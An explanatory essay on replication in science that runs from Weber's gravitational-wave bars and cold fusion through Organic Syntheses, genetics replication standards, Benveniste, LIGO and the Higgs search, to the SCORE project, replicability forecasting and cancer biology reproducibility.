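In the 1960s Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland set up aluminium cylinders two metres long that a passing gravitational wave should cause to vibrate. Their sensors could detect a change in length of about 10⁻¹⁶ metres, according to *Gravitation radiation observations* (2017). Other disturbances can shake a cylinder, so Weber looked for moments when two distant cylinders responded together. In 1969 he announced 17 such coincidences between detectors about 1,000 kilometres apart, as *A brief history of gravitational wave research* (2016) recounts. Other groups built detectors and found nothing.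 Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, ran a detector similar to Weber's for six months and recorded a single pulse, which was most likely noise.

Weber did not concede. Collins interviewed physicists on both sides during the 1970s and found that they disagreed about which detectors were reliable. A physicist who believed that strong waves were reaching the Earth would conclude that a bar that detected nothing was badly built, while one who doubted it would conclude that Weber's bar, which kept registering signals, was faulty. Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that experiment alone could not resolve this circularity, and that the physicists had ended the dispute partly by other means, such as judging which colleagues to trust.

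The philosopher Allan Franklin replied in 1994 that the critics had broken the circle by ordinary scientific methods. They fed pulses of known energy into their bars to test whether the bars registered them, and their method of analysis picked up the pulses better than Weber's did. Weber answered that real waves might have a different shape, which his analysis would catch, so critics tried his analysis on their own data and still found nothing. They also found plain mistakes in his work. A programming error had produced nearly all the coincidences on one of his tapes. He had also reported coincidences with another laboratory's detector, but because of a confusion over time zones, the matching records were made more than four hours apart.

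Collins replied that calibration assumes the artificial pulse is enough like a real wave, which was part of the dispute. His objection holds for the pulses but not for the programming error or the problem with the clocks, which the critics could find without taking any view on gravitational waves. Franklin seems to have the better argument about Weber, mainly because the critics had several independent checks.

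In cold fusion, scientists can use independent checks to expose a false success much more easily than to confirm a failure. They can calibrate a calorimeter or a neutron detector to check whether a cell is really producing heat or neutrons. That was how the MIT physicists refuted the Utah gamma-ray peak, and Messinger and colleagues agree that Fleischmann and Pons blundered there. But nobody has a palladium rod that is known to work, so a laboratory whose cells do nothing can't show that it prepared them properly.

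### The cost of a wrong refusal

Messinger and colleagues' other main argument would stand even if everyone had run the experiments perfectly. It draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who holds that scientists should consider the consequences of being wrong when they decide how much evidence to require. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because missing a real heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. A criminal court accepts that some guilty people will go free because convicting the innocent is worse.

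Wrongly rejecting cold fusion might have deprived the world of an abundant source of clean energy. The panel had found no "convincing evidence" for such a source. Messinger and colleagues think that, with so much at stake, it should have asked whether there was convincing evidence *against* any phenomenon of interest. They found no explicit mention in the panel's report of the harm a wrong rejection could do, and no sign that *Nature*'s editors considered it.

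Suppose that a $10 million research programme would reveal a working cold fusion process if one existed, and that the process would be worth $1 trillion. The programme would be worth funding if the probability that such a process exists were above 1 in 100,000. A physicist could therefore be 99.9% sure that cold fusion was an error and still have good reason to fund the research.

But this argument is about what to investigate. A large potential payoff doesn't make the claim more likely to be true, and it is no reason to cite a result as established or to build on it. The calculation also looks less favorable once other long shots compete for the same money, since anyone can attach a trillion-dollar payoff to a poor idea. And the standard that Messinger and colleagues propose may be impossible to meet. By the reasoning in the panel's preamble, convincing evidence against the phenomenon might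 never arrive, in which case scientists would have to keep the case open forever.

The panel's recommendations fit the argument from cost better than Messinger and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who thinks a claim is probably false but would be very valuable if true should recommend roughly what the panel did, which was modest support without a special programme. The more serious failure was that the field's reputation made such support hard for scientists to get and risky to accept.

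### Fifteen more years, then thirty

The case for the original verdict has grown stronger in one important respect, because nobody has since produced an experiment that works on demand.

A claim needs more evidence the more it conflicts with established theory. Suppose a physicist in 1989 gave cold fusion one chance in a million because it contradicted much that was already known. A successful replication with a likelihood ratio of 32, as in the earlier example of the walking study, would raise this to only about 1 in 31,000. Four successes with independent errors would bring it to roughly even odds. Evidence can therefore establish a claim that conflicts with theory, but scattered, unreliable successes are not enough. Messinger and colleagues argue that known mechanisms can raise fusion rates inside metals, but accept that the best-established ones can't account for most of the reported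 anomalies.

In 2004 the US Department of Energy reviewed the field again at the request of its researchers. Eighteen reviewers read a survey paper by Hagelstein, McKubre and others, and nine of them also attended a one-day meeting. A third of the reviewers were at least "somewhat convinced" that nuclear reactions had occurred at low energies. Nearly all agreed that funding agencies should consider well-designed individual proposals. The department concluded that its reviewers had reached much the same conclusions as the 1989 panel. The split suggests that competent scientists could take the evidence seriously, but two-thirds of the reviewers were unconvinced even after fifteen years of further work.

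Google paid for the next large attempt, which began in 2015 and remained confidential until 2019. It funded about 30 researchers across about 12 projects, and they thought the 1989 judgement might have been premature. The University of Maryland's *Scientists Revisit the Cold Case of Cold Fusion* reports that they found no evidence of cold fusion and were still looking for a reference experiment that any competent laboratory could repeat. They learned a good deal about how metals absorb hydrogen. They also found it difficult to create the conditions that cold fusion supposedly requires, so they declined to rule it out.

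Messinger and colleagues object that these experiments, too, were not real replications, since nobody has ever fully specified the original conditions. Scientific American's *Genie in a Bottle* describes how such replies look to sceptics, who hear that validation is always close and that there is always a reason to discount the failures. Both descriptions of the situation are fair, but the blame for it has shifted since 1989. A rushed laboratory in April 1989 could reasonably say that it lacked full instructions. After thirty years, only the people who say they have seen the effect could supply those instructions, and McKubre himself complained that people with strong positive results were often unwilling to disclose their results.

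Companies could settle the matter by selling a device. Clean Planet, a Japanese firm, announced in 2021 that it would develop industrial boilers with the manufacturer Miura, and it won a grant of 1 billion yen from Tokyo's government in 2025. Messinger and colleagues consider it one of the leaders, but in 2026 they wrote only that it or another group might one day release a working prototype reactor.

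The US government has tried to end the stalemate. Its agency for high-risk energy research, ARPA-E, held a workshop in 2021 on "low-energy nuclear reactions", as researchers now usually call the subject. The agency acknowledged that the field had neither a widely accepted, repeatable experiment nor a sound theory. Researchers could not get adequate funding to develop such an experiment until they already had one. In February 2023 the agency awarded $10 million to eight teams, according to Nuclear News' *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions* (2023).

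The programme's design addresses several of the problems of 1989. ARPA-E gave priority to neutrons, gamma rays and charged particles over excess heat, which is easier to mismeasure. ARPA-E's *Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* lists a $902,213 award to the University of Michigan to measure radiation from such experiments and compare any apparent signal with the background. Texas Tech University provides a similar service to the other teams. This is close to what Franklin recommended, because someone other than the discoverer checks the instruments. MIT received the largest award, $2 million, to test prominent claims by looking for neutrons and unnatural isotope ratios.

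### Fusion driven by a beam

Messinger and colleagues think early results suggest that the programme is succeeding. They cite *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* (Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues, 2025), in which an ARPA-E-funded team placed a palladium or titanium foil between an electrochemical cell and a vacuum chamber. The cell pushed deuterium into the foil from one side while a beam of deuterium ions struck the other. Physicists expect the fusion rate to fall exponentially as the beam energy drops, but it levelled off below a collision energy of 2,500 electronvolts. At the lowest energy, 250 electronvolts, the rate was more than 10¹⁸ times what theory predicts for bare nuclei.

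That factor is so large mainly because the predicted rate is close to zero. The measured rates were many orders of magnitude too low to be useful for energy. There may also be a fairly ordinary explanation. *Thermal deuteron-deuteron fusion in metallic targets* (2026) attributes a plateau of this kind to heat, since each arriving ion briefly heats a tiny track through the metal to thousands of degrees, making the deuterium there move and react faster.

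When the team switched off the beam and left the electrochemical cell running, the proton count fell to the background level. The team mentions this in passing, but it is the observation most relevant to the 1989 claim. The foils and the electrolyte differed from those in Utah, so this was not a replication either. But a sceptic would expect this result from palladium full of deuterium with nothing else acting on it.

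The same distinction applies to a better-known result. In August 2025, a University of British Columbia group led by Curtis Berlinguette, who had worked on the Google programme, published a paper in *Nature* on its "Thunderbird Reactor". The reactor is a benchtop particle accelerator that fires deuterium ions into palladium, where some of them fuse with deuterium already in the metal. When the researchers switched on an electrochemical cell to load more deuterium from the other side, the fusion rate rose by an average of 15%.

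The New World's *Has the case for fusion gone cold?* explains why this does not vindicate Fleischmann and Pons. The beam causes the fusion, and electrochemistry only gives it more deuterium to hit. The beam's collisions had energies of around 15,000 electronvolts, several hundred thousand times the energy of atoms moving about at room temperature. Fleischmann and Pons had no beam in Utah, where electrochemistry was supposed to cause the fusion by itself.

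Nature Asia puts the output of the Vancouver group's reactor at about a billionth of a watt for 15 watts of input. Fleischmann and Pons claimed 1.75 watts of excess heat from one rod, more than a billion times as much. A billionth of a watt of ordinary deuterium fusion releases about 850 neutrons a second, enough for the Vancouver group to detect, but no calorimeter in the 1989 dispute could have registered so little heat. This is why the missing neutrons were such strong evidence against the Utah claim.

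Researchers may yet find that metals affect fusion in useful ways. In August 2026 Berkeley Lab (2026) was offering to license a method that uses alpha particles from a radioactive source, instead of an accelerator, to trigger fusion in loaded metal. But success with such methods would not show that scientists were wrong to reject the Utah evidence. Similarly, Weber's critics were right about his coincidences even though the LIGO observatory detected a gravitational wave in 2015.

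## Journals and fields that require a replication before publication

In a few chemistry journals and most of human genetics, authors usually cannot publish a finding until it has been replicated. Fleischmann and Pons, by contrast, announced their result before other laboratories tried to repeat it.

### Organic Syntheses

*Organic Syntheses*, a journal founded in 1921, publishes instructions for making organic compounds. Before the journal accepts an article, one of its editors must make the compound in their own laboratory by following the authors' instructions. *Instructions for Authors*, by editor in chief Danheiser (2025), requires the checkers to complete at least two successful runs of every step, one of them on exactly the authors' scale. Their yield, the share of the theoretically possible product they obtain, should be no more than about 5% below what the authors reported. If the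 checkers run into trouble, they ask the authors for advice. If they have to change the procedure, the journal prints the changed version. The published yields are always the checkers' own.

Checkers at Organic Syntheses often have to modify a procedure's conditions before they can reproduce the result, so the check corrects procedures as well as screening them. This is part of the reason the journal now lists checkers as "Checking Authors".

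Some submissions still fail replication. *Solving Organic Chemistry's Oldest Problem* (2013), a post on the chemistry blog Depth-First, quotes an editorial by Danheiser that put the rejection rate at about 12% for 1982–2005 and 3–5% more recently. *Reproducibility in Chemical Research* (Bergman and Danheiser, 2016) gave a rate of 7.5% for 2010–2016. The chemists whose submissions failed knew that an editor would repeat their work, so Bergman and Danheiser assume that these chemists really did obtain the results they reported.

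When a replication fails, the cause is often a condition that nobody knew mattered. Faul and Brummond (2023), in *A Celebration of the Publication of the 100th Volume of Organic Syntheses*, describe a reaction that failed in one laboratory because the zinc was too pure. The reaction needed traces of lead, less than 0.1 per cent, which ordinary zinc powder happened to contain. Chemists now add a lead salt. Once the missing ingredient was found, the reaction worked for other people, unlike cold fusion, whose defenders have often blamed failed replications on the palladium.

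Readers come to the journal for instructions, and instructions that work in only one laboratory are bad ones. The journal will therefore reject a procedure if the editor can only get a 50% yield, even if the chemist who submitted it honestly obtained 80%. Most of its rejections may be wrong in the sense that the chemist's claim was true, but rejected chemists lose little because they can publish elsewhere. The rejection figures do not show how often the journal wrongly accepts a procedure that passes the check but later fails for readers.

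The main drawback of repeating every synthesis before publication is the labour. Faul and Brummond put the output of *Organic Syntheses* at some 7,000 reactions in a century, while the commercial database SciFinder covers about 150 million. *Inorganic Syntheses* has a similar rule, but few other journals do. Without such a rule, chemists may never repeat a synthesis. Sholl (2026), in *Examination of Replicate Syntheses of Metal Organic Frameworks*, followed up 130 porous materials 11–17 years after chemists first reported them and found no published repeat for 83%. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (2026) treats the 7.5% failure rate at *Organic Syntheses* as a likely lower bound for the rest of chemistry. That seems right, since authors elsewhere write shorter instructions and don't expect anyone to check them.

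### Why small genetic studies misled people

Human geneticists adopted their rule after a long run of false findings. Until the mid-2000s, searching the whole genome was too expensive, so researchers picked a "candidate gene" that seemed relevant to a disease and compared how often a variant of it occurred in people with and without the disease. For depression, a popular candidate was the gene for a protein that transports serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. According to *The Genetics of Major Depression* (2014), researchers had tested almost 200 genes for a link with depression, with few robust findings.

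Kraft, Zeggini and Ioannidis (2009), in *Replication in Genome-Wide Association Studies*, blame small samples and a 5% significance threshold that did not account for how few variants affect any one disease. They suppose, for illustration, that about 100 of 10 million variants affect a given trait, a base rate of 1 in 100,000. A positive result from a study with 80% power and a 5% threshold has a likelihood ratio of 16, so a variant that passes has only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of being a true cause or marker. One successful replication like the one described for the walking study, with a likelihood ratio of 32, would raise this to about 1 in 200. Researchers hoped their knowledge of biology would let them pick variants much better than chance, but for depression it seems not to have.

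Statistical power was also usually far below 80%. In 103 studies from 2000–2009 that looked for genes whose effect depended on a person's circumstances, the median sample was 345 people. The strongest single variant found by a large later study of depression raises the odds of the illness by about 4%, and detecting it with 80% power would take about 34,000 people, even at the 5% significance level. Publication bias hid the problem, because positive results were published more often than negative ones. In the same 103 studies, 96% of the new findings were statistically significant, compared with only 27% of the attempts to replicate earlier findings.

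Some apparent replications did not repeat the original test. A second team would often measure different variants in the same gene, find that one was significant, and announce that it had confirmed the gene. A team that tests 20 unrelated variants at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant by luck. The gene *DTNBP1* gained support as a cause of schizophrenia in this way, through studies that each reported a different risky version.

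### What the 2007 working group asked for

Two US research institutes convened geneticists, statisticians and journal editors to decide what should count as a replication. The NCI-NHGRI Working Group on Replication in Association Studies (2007), in *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations*, asked for a second sample large enough to distinguish the proposed effect from no effect. This sample should preferably be independent, because researchers were tempted to split one good study into two weak ones and call the second half a replication. The second team should study the same trait in a similar population and find an effect of similar size in the same direction, for the same variant or one that people almost always inherit with it.

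The group did not want to make replication compulsory for every first report. It thought an unreplicated study could still be useful if its authors called it preliminary and released all their results. It would also relax the standard for rare diseases, where there may be no second group of patients, and for harmful exposures that nobody could ethically repeat. By 2009, according to Kraft and colleagues, many high-profile journals were stricter and would not publish a genetic association without concrete evidence of replication.

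### How the threshold and the second sample work together

By then geneticists could test hundreds of thousands of variants at once. A study that tests a million variants at the 5% level would produce about 50,000 false associations. The usual "genome-wide" threshold is therefore 5 in 100 million, which is 5% divided by a million.

Such a strict threshold requires very large samples. Kraft and colleagues calculated the power to detect a common variant that raises the odds of diabetes by 20%. One study with 1,924 patients had 13% power, and three studies combined, with 4,549 patients, had 82%. If 1 in 100,000 variants tested has such an effect, the odds that an association crossing the threshold is real are about 27 to 1 in the single study and about 164 to 1 in the combined sample.

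Tests in two samples can also meet the genome-wide threshold together. Suppose a team tests a million variants and carries forward those that pass at 1 in 10,000, including about 100 false ones. It then tests these in new people at 1 in 2,000. A false variant has a 5 in 100 million chance of passing both tests, which equals the genome-wide threshold. Kraft and colleagues point out that this saves money but does not add power, since testing every variant in everyone would detect more.

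The threshold guards only against chance findings, however. If the patients in a study have more southern European ancestry than the healthy people, any variant that is more common in southern Europe will look like a cause of the disease, and a larger sample will make the false result more significant. A second sample from elsewhere may not have the same imbalance. But Kraft and colleagues warn that replication cannot remove a bias that many studies share, and the effects geneticists look for are about as small as the effects of these biases.

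A failed replication can also mislead. One of the strongest signals in a British diabetes study was in the gene *FTO*, but a second team did not find it because they had matched their patients and healthy volunteers for body mass. *FTO* affects diabetes by making people heavier, so the matching removed the effect. Researchers worked this out quickly, and the *FTO* variant became the first with a well-replicated link to obesity.

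### Measured replication rates

In 2019 a team of geneticists published the largest test of genes that earlier studies had linked to depression. They filed their analysis plan in advance and tested the 18 most-studied genes in samples of about 62,000 to 443,000 people. Of the 16 best-known variants, only one passed even a lenient statistical threshold, for a link to current symptoms, and its effect was so small that detecting it reliably would take over 100,000 people. The team did not find the stronger effects that many earlier papers had reported in people who had suffered trauma or poverty. As a set, the 18 genes were no more closely linked to depression than other genes.

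Supporters of the candidate genes had objected that large studies measure depression crudely. The team simulated an extreme case by assigning half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma at random. Even then, a sample of this size would almost certainly have revealed any effect large enough for a typical small study to find. Most of the earlier findings therefore seem very unlikely to be true.

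The same team tried to replicate the 16 strongest findings from a genome-wide study of depression in about 115,000 other people, and three replicated. The tests had a median power of only 14%, and the team calculated that between two and seven should replicate if the findings were real. A rule that denied credit to the other 13 would probably have rejected mostly sound results.

Genome-wide findings have replicated much better than candidate-gene findings when the second sample was large enough. *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* (2024) lists replication rates of 76–85% in several collections of health records, and 66% in an earlier test that counted only associations the sample had the power to detect. In *LabWAS* (2020), 982 of 1,313 known associations with laboratory tests (75%) replicated, and lack of power seemed to explain most of the failures. In 2008, *Is Replication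 the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* had predicted that genome-wide findings would be very difficult to replicate, as candidate-gene findings had been.

More recently, *Ratio-Driven Lipoprotein Mapping Refines Genetic Pathways of Cardiometabolic Risk* (2026) tested whether genetic associations with fats in the blood would replicate. Among associations with more than 80% power, 140 of 163 (86%) replicated for individual measurements and 185 of 228 (81%) for ratios between them. With power only somewhat above 80%, these are roughly the rates to expect if nearly every association is real. The test was fairly easy, though, because all the locations in the genome already had known links to related traits.

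Tkachenko, Changalidis and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of Known and Identification of Novel Associations in Biobank-Scale Datasets*, found 37,148 variants with a genome-wide association in a British collection, a Finnish one or the two combined, and only 9.5% were shared. This is not a failure rate, because a real variant can miss the strict threshold in one collection when too few people there have the disease. First estimates of a variant's effect also tend to be too high, because a variant is more likely to cross a strict threshold when luck has exaggerated its effect. Geneticists call this the "winner's curse", and a team that plans its replication around the exaggerated figure will recruit too few people. *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability* (2017) examined the problem in 100 papers.

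### Benveniste's vanishing antibodies

In June 1988 *Nature* published a paper by the French immunologist Jacques Benveniste and twelve co-authors. The paper had met a replication requirement, but its result was almost certainly wrong. Benveniste worked with basophils, white blood cells that contain granules of histamine and other chemicals. A certain antibody makes the cells release their granules, and they then no longer take up a coloured dye. A technician counts the coloured cells under a microscope, and a lower count means a stronger reaction.

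Benveniste's team diluted the antibody repeatedly, shaking the tube each time, and reported that the cells still reacted at dilutions of up to 1 in 10¹²⁰. Long before that point, the solution should contain no antibody. The result appeared to support homeopathy, whose practitioners use similar dilutions, and contradicted basic chemistry.

Maddox, the editor, asked for confirmation from other laboratories before he would publish. Groups in Israel, Italy and Canada reported the effect, and their members became co-authors. Maddox still doubted it. He printed the paper with an editorial reservation, on condition that he could send investigators to watch the experiment.

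He went himself in July, with the magician James Randi and Walter Stewart, a scientist at the US National Institutes of Health known for investigating misconduct. The effect appeared when the technicians knew which tubes were which. The visitors then coded the tubes, sealed the key in an envelope and taped it to the laboratory ceiling. In three runs with the coded tubes, the highly diluted antibody did no better than plain water.

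The visitors also noticed that repeated counts of the same sample agreed too well. If a technician counts about 64 cells in one drop, chance should make the next count differ by roughly eight, but the recorded counts were often closer than that. A technician who knows the first count may unconsciously steer the second towards it. Bergman and Danheiser, who list Benveniste's work beside cold fusion as a case of sincere error, describe an experiment by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal on this kind of bias. Rosenthal assigned rats to experimenters at random, but told some that their rats were good at mazes and others that theirs were bad. The supposedly good rats did better.

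Benveniste objected that a few days with a magician in the room was not a fair test, and he defended the effect until his death in 2004. His objection had some merit. But in 1993 a team at University College London reported that it had followed his methods as closely as possible and found nothing consistent with his claims, although its data contained some variation it could not explain.

The original confirmations were weak evidence because the laboratories shared a method that depended on someone's judgement at the microscope. The paper reported some blinded runs, so the observers' expectations may not explain all the results, but Benveniste's collaborators had organised those runs themselves. Maddox had asked for more laboratories when he needed a different kind of check, and he learned more from having one outsider hold the code than from three additional teams.

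### Experiments with a built-in duplicate

Some experiments cost so much that nobody will build a second one just to check the first. Physicists often deal with this by building two detectors from the start.

LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, has one detector in Washington State and another about 3,000 kilometres away in Louisiana. Like Weber's aluminium cylinders, they are meant to detect the same wave at nearly the same moment. On 14 September 2015 both recorded a matching signal about 7 milliseconds apart, within the 10 milliseconds a wave could take to travel between them at the speed of light. To find out how often noise would produce such a match, the physicists shifted one detector's record in time against the other's, so that any remaining matches had to be accidental. They concluded that noise would produce a match like this less than once in 203,000 years.

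LIGO's two detectors are far enough apart that a passing lorry, small earthquake or electronic fault at one site does not affect the other. But they share the same basic design, and one collaboration calibrates both and analyses their data, largely with the same software. In 2010 a few members secretly planted a fake signal in both detectors as a drill, and their colleagues had drafted a paper before they learned it was fake. After the 2015 signal, the team had to rule out another planted signal as well as natural noise.

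In August 2017, LIGO and the European detector Virgo observed two neutron stars merging, and this time the support was much more independent. NASA's Fermi satellite recorded a burst of gamma rays 1.7 seconds after the merger, and within half a day astronomers with ordinary telescopes had found a new point of light in the same part of the sky. An error in LIGO's software could not have caused the gamma rays or the light.

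The two experiments that found the Higgs boson in 2012, ATLAS and CMS, are less alike than LIGO's detectors. Separate collaborations, each of about 3,000 scientists, built them with different magnets and different devices for measuring the energy of particles. Both reached "five sigma", meaning that background processes alone would produce so large an excess about once in 3.5 million tries. The masses they measured, 126.0 and 125.3 billion electronvolts, agreed within their margins of error. But both experiments used collisions from the same accelerator, CERN's Large Hadron Collider. They also used much of the same theory and simulation software to predict what those collisions would look like without a Higgs boson, so a serious mistake in what they shared could have misled both teams.

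Two separate detectors can show the same false signal by chance. In December 2015 ATLAS and CMS both reported a small excess of photon pairs at around 750 billion electronvolts, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers about the new particle it might represent. By August 2016 both teams had collected much more data, and the excess had disappeared. Neither team had claimed a discovery, because neither excess came close to five sigma once they had allowed for all the other energies at which one could have appeared.

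## What large replication projects found in psychology, social science and biology

*Organic Syntheses* and many genetics journals require a replication before they publish. Most journals don't, so researchers have to repeat published studies to find out how many would meet that requirement. Several large groups have done this since the early 2010s, and roughly half of the results they tested have held up.

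The best-known early attempt was in psychology. In 2015 Brian Nosek and a large group of colleagues, the Open Science Collaboration, reported replications of 100 published studies. Nearly all the original results had been statistically significant, but only a little over a third of the replications were significant in the same direction. The 39% figure in the New York Times (2026) is the share that the replicating teams judged successful. Psychologists soon disputed what the failures meant. Because the project covered only psychology, it left open whether the rest of social science would do better.

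### How SCORE chose and repeated its studies

A much broader test began in 2019 with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Adam Russell, then a manager there, wanted something like a credit score for science, which officials could use to judge whether a finding was solid enough to base a policy on. The programme, Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), eventually involved 865 researchers. Some predicted which claims would replicate, some reanalysed the original data, and others carried out the replications.

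Tyner and colleagues describe the replications in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. The organisers drew a random sample of 3,900 papers, balanced by journal and by year from 2009 to 2018, from 62 journals in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. They made 1,500 of these papers eligible for replication and looked for a team with the right expertise for each. Teams started on 198 papers and finished 164, which contained 274 of the claims.

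Each team wrote a detailed plan, using the original materials where it could get them, and sent it to an independent editor. The editor recruited reviewers, including at least one original author if any agreed. Reviewers had to judge whether the plan was a good-faith test of the original claim, and teams could change the method if that improved the test. Each team registered its approved plan publicly before starting the research. This procedure dealt with part of what went wrong with cold fusion in 1989, because an original author who thinks a test is unfair is more convincing if he objects before seeing the result.

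Teams collected new data for 98 of the papers. For the other 66, they found existing data that the original papers had not used. The replications had a median sample of 545, compared with 206 in the originals. Their median power was 99.6%, assuming the true effect was as big as the original paper reported.

### Half the papers, and much smaller effects

Tyner and colleagues found that 49.3% of the papers replicated by the usual test, which requires a significant result with the same pattern as the original. That is 80.8 of 164 papers. The count is fractional because a paper with three tested claims, one of which replicated, counts as a third of a success. If every claim counts equally, 151 of 274 replicated, or 55.1%.

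Replication rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but education had only 13 papers, and differences of this size could easily have arisen by chance. Rates were also similar for teams that gathered new data (47.8%) and teams that used existing data (51.4%).

The median effect, measured as a correlation where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that another accounts for, so the typical share fell from about 6% to about 1%. The effect was smaller in the replication for four papers in five.

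In 9.7% of the papers, weighted in the same way, the replication found a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction. If an effect does not exist, chance should produce such a reversal only about 2.5% of the time. So some of these relationships probably do run the other way in the new sample, either because circumstances had changed or because one of the two studies had a systematic fault.

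### Why 13 definitions of success gave 13 answers

Tyner and colleagues applied 12 other definitions of success to the same replications, as far as the data allowed. The resulting success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%.

The invented study of walking and memory shows how this can happen. The 100 walkers recalled 1.1 more words on average than the 100 sitters. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of three words. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, is then 0.3 to 1.9 words. A second team tests 400 students and finds a difference of only 0.3 words, with an interval from −0.3 to 0.9.

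| Definition of success | Applied to the walking study | Verdict | Rate in SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pooled data show a significant effect | Pooled difference 0.57, interval 0.1 to 1.0 | Success | 74.8% |
| The replication is significant in the same direction | Interval −0.3 to 0.9 includes zero | Failure | 49.3% |
| The original effect lies inside the replication's interval | 1.1 is above 0.9 | Failure | 28.6% |

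Pooling is lenient because it counts the original evidence again. The second sample is twice as large and gets twice the weight, but the first result would not have been chosen for replication if it hadn't been significant. Given that first result, the pooled difference would be significant about 29% of the time even if walking did nothing for memory, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary significance test. The pooled test therefore seems a poor choice for a norm meant to keep out false claims, unless there is good reason to trust the original estimate.

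The strictest definition requires the effect to be about the same size as before, so a replication can "fail" even when it supports the original claim. If the second team had tested 4,000 students and again found a difference of 0.3 words, its interval would be about 0.1 to 0.5. That is strong evidence that walking helps a little, but the replication would still fail because the original estimate of 1.1 is outside the interval. Because of the winner's curse, many real effects will fail this test. It suits someone who needs to know the size of an effect, such as a ministry deciding whether a programme is worth its cost. A psychologist who only wants to know whether walking helps at all should prefer the significance test.

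*Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) simulated studies like those in SCORE and found that, at typical sample sizes, none of the methods could reliably judge replication success from one original study and one replication. It also reanalysed the real data with methods that pool both results but correct for exaggeration in the original. The corrected estimates were much closer to the replications than to the originals. Even so, these methods rejected the hypothesis of no effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of the pairs, which suggests that there was some real effect behind a fair number of the "failed" claims.

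### The studies that nobody repeated

SCORE sampled papers at random, but the completed replications were not a random sample. Only 11% of the eligible papers had a completed replication, and which ones did depended on cost, time and whether a suitable team volunteered. Psychology made up 25% of the eligible papers but 35% of those with a completed replication, while political science fell from 14% to 9%. A study that needs only a few hundred volunteers and a questionnaire is much easier to repeat than one that follows families for ten years. Tyner and colleagues do not claim to know whether expensive studies replicate better, perhaps because researchers take more care over them, or worse, perhaps because others rarely check them.

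They also chose only positive results, usually meaning significant ones, which introduces the winner's curse. To see how much SCORE's own selection mattered, the organisers extracted every claim, significant or not, from 200 of the papers. Of 3,066 claims, 89.6% were significant, so choosing only the positive ones left out about one in ten. This figure doesn't account for the many negative results that researchers and journals had already filtered out before SCORE began.

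Because SCORE left out null results, it shows how often published claims of an effect hold up, but not how often researchers wrongly concluded that an effect was absent.

### Forecasts in place of replications

Russell hoped that forecasts could replace most of this work. Two SCORE teams collected forecasts from people for about 3,000 papers. In Replication Markets, participants traded assets linked to whether a claim would replicate, so the market price served as a probability. In repliCATS, groups held a structured discussion of each claim, and the organisers combined their estimates mathematically.

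In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, Mody and colleagues checked both methods against 37 replications. The markets classified 73% of the claims correctly and the discussion groups 68%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. For both methods, a randomly chosen claim that replicated had a 76% chance of having received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen claim that did not. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives higher success rates, 78% for the markets and 76% for the groups, using each method's best-performing measure.

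A formula can predict whether results will replicate about as well as a prediction market can. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, combined each original p-value (the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there is no effect) with an estimate of how large true effects usually are in that field. Their predictions for the 2015 psychology project and two later projects in economics and social science had a smaller average squared error than the markets' predictions. Much of what the traders knew may therefore have been that results with p-values barely under the 5% threshold are less likely to replicate.

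In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) tested three early AI systems developed for SCORE. The systems' scores somewhat resembled human forecasts but did not distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not.

The Center then opened the problem to outside teams, who could use language models, agents or any other automated method. It graded them by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A team that answers 50% every time scores 0.25. None of the ten teams in the first round beat that score. In the second, after the organisers had released the first round's outcomes for training, all 15 teams did. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that only 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25 on 41 claims, drawn this time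 from a separate project on health behaviour. Still, 61% of the fifth of claims that the models rated highest replicated, compared with 29% of the fifth they rated lowest. The models' main problem was overconfidence. The Center had written in its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* that models would need to score below 0.20 consistently to be a viable solution.

*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that markets with both human and artificial traders matched or beat markets with only artificial traders in most cases.

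None of these forecasts is accurate enough to decide who gets credit. If a method is right 75% of the time, both for claims that will replicate and for claims that won't, a favourable forecast has a likelihood ratio of 3 and would raise a 50% probability to 75%. Passing an actual replication with 80% power has a ratio of 32 and would raise it to 97%. The forecast also covers only whether the claim will replicate, which is not quite the same as whether it is true. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes for classic psychology findings, and concluded that running the replication is much more informative. Forecasts seem better suited to choosing which claims to replicate first.

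### Cancer biology: 193 experiments planned, 50 completed

In laboratory biology, the first difficulty was carrying out a replication at all. Two drug companies, Bayer and Amgen, had alarmed cancer researchers by reporting that they could confirm only 25% and 11%, respectively, of the promising studies they had tried to build on. But the companies released very little about which studies had failed or how they had tested them, so outsiders could not verify their findings.

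From 2013 to 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology publicly attempted to repeat 193 experiments from 53 of the most influential cancer papers of 2010–2012. It completed 50 of them, from 23 papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) explains what happened to the rest.

No paper described any of the 193 experiments fully enough for another laboratory to repeat it without asking questions. Some papers omitted the number of cells injected into each mouse, or the days when researchers took measurements. One paper on a drug for prostate tumours in mice gave no detailed protocol for growing or removing the tumours, so the replicating laboratory used its own standard method. The data needed to plan a suitable sample size were public for only four experiments, and the team never obtained them for 68% of the experiments.

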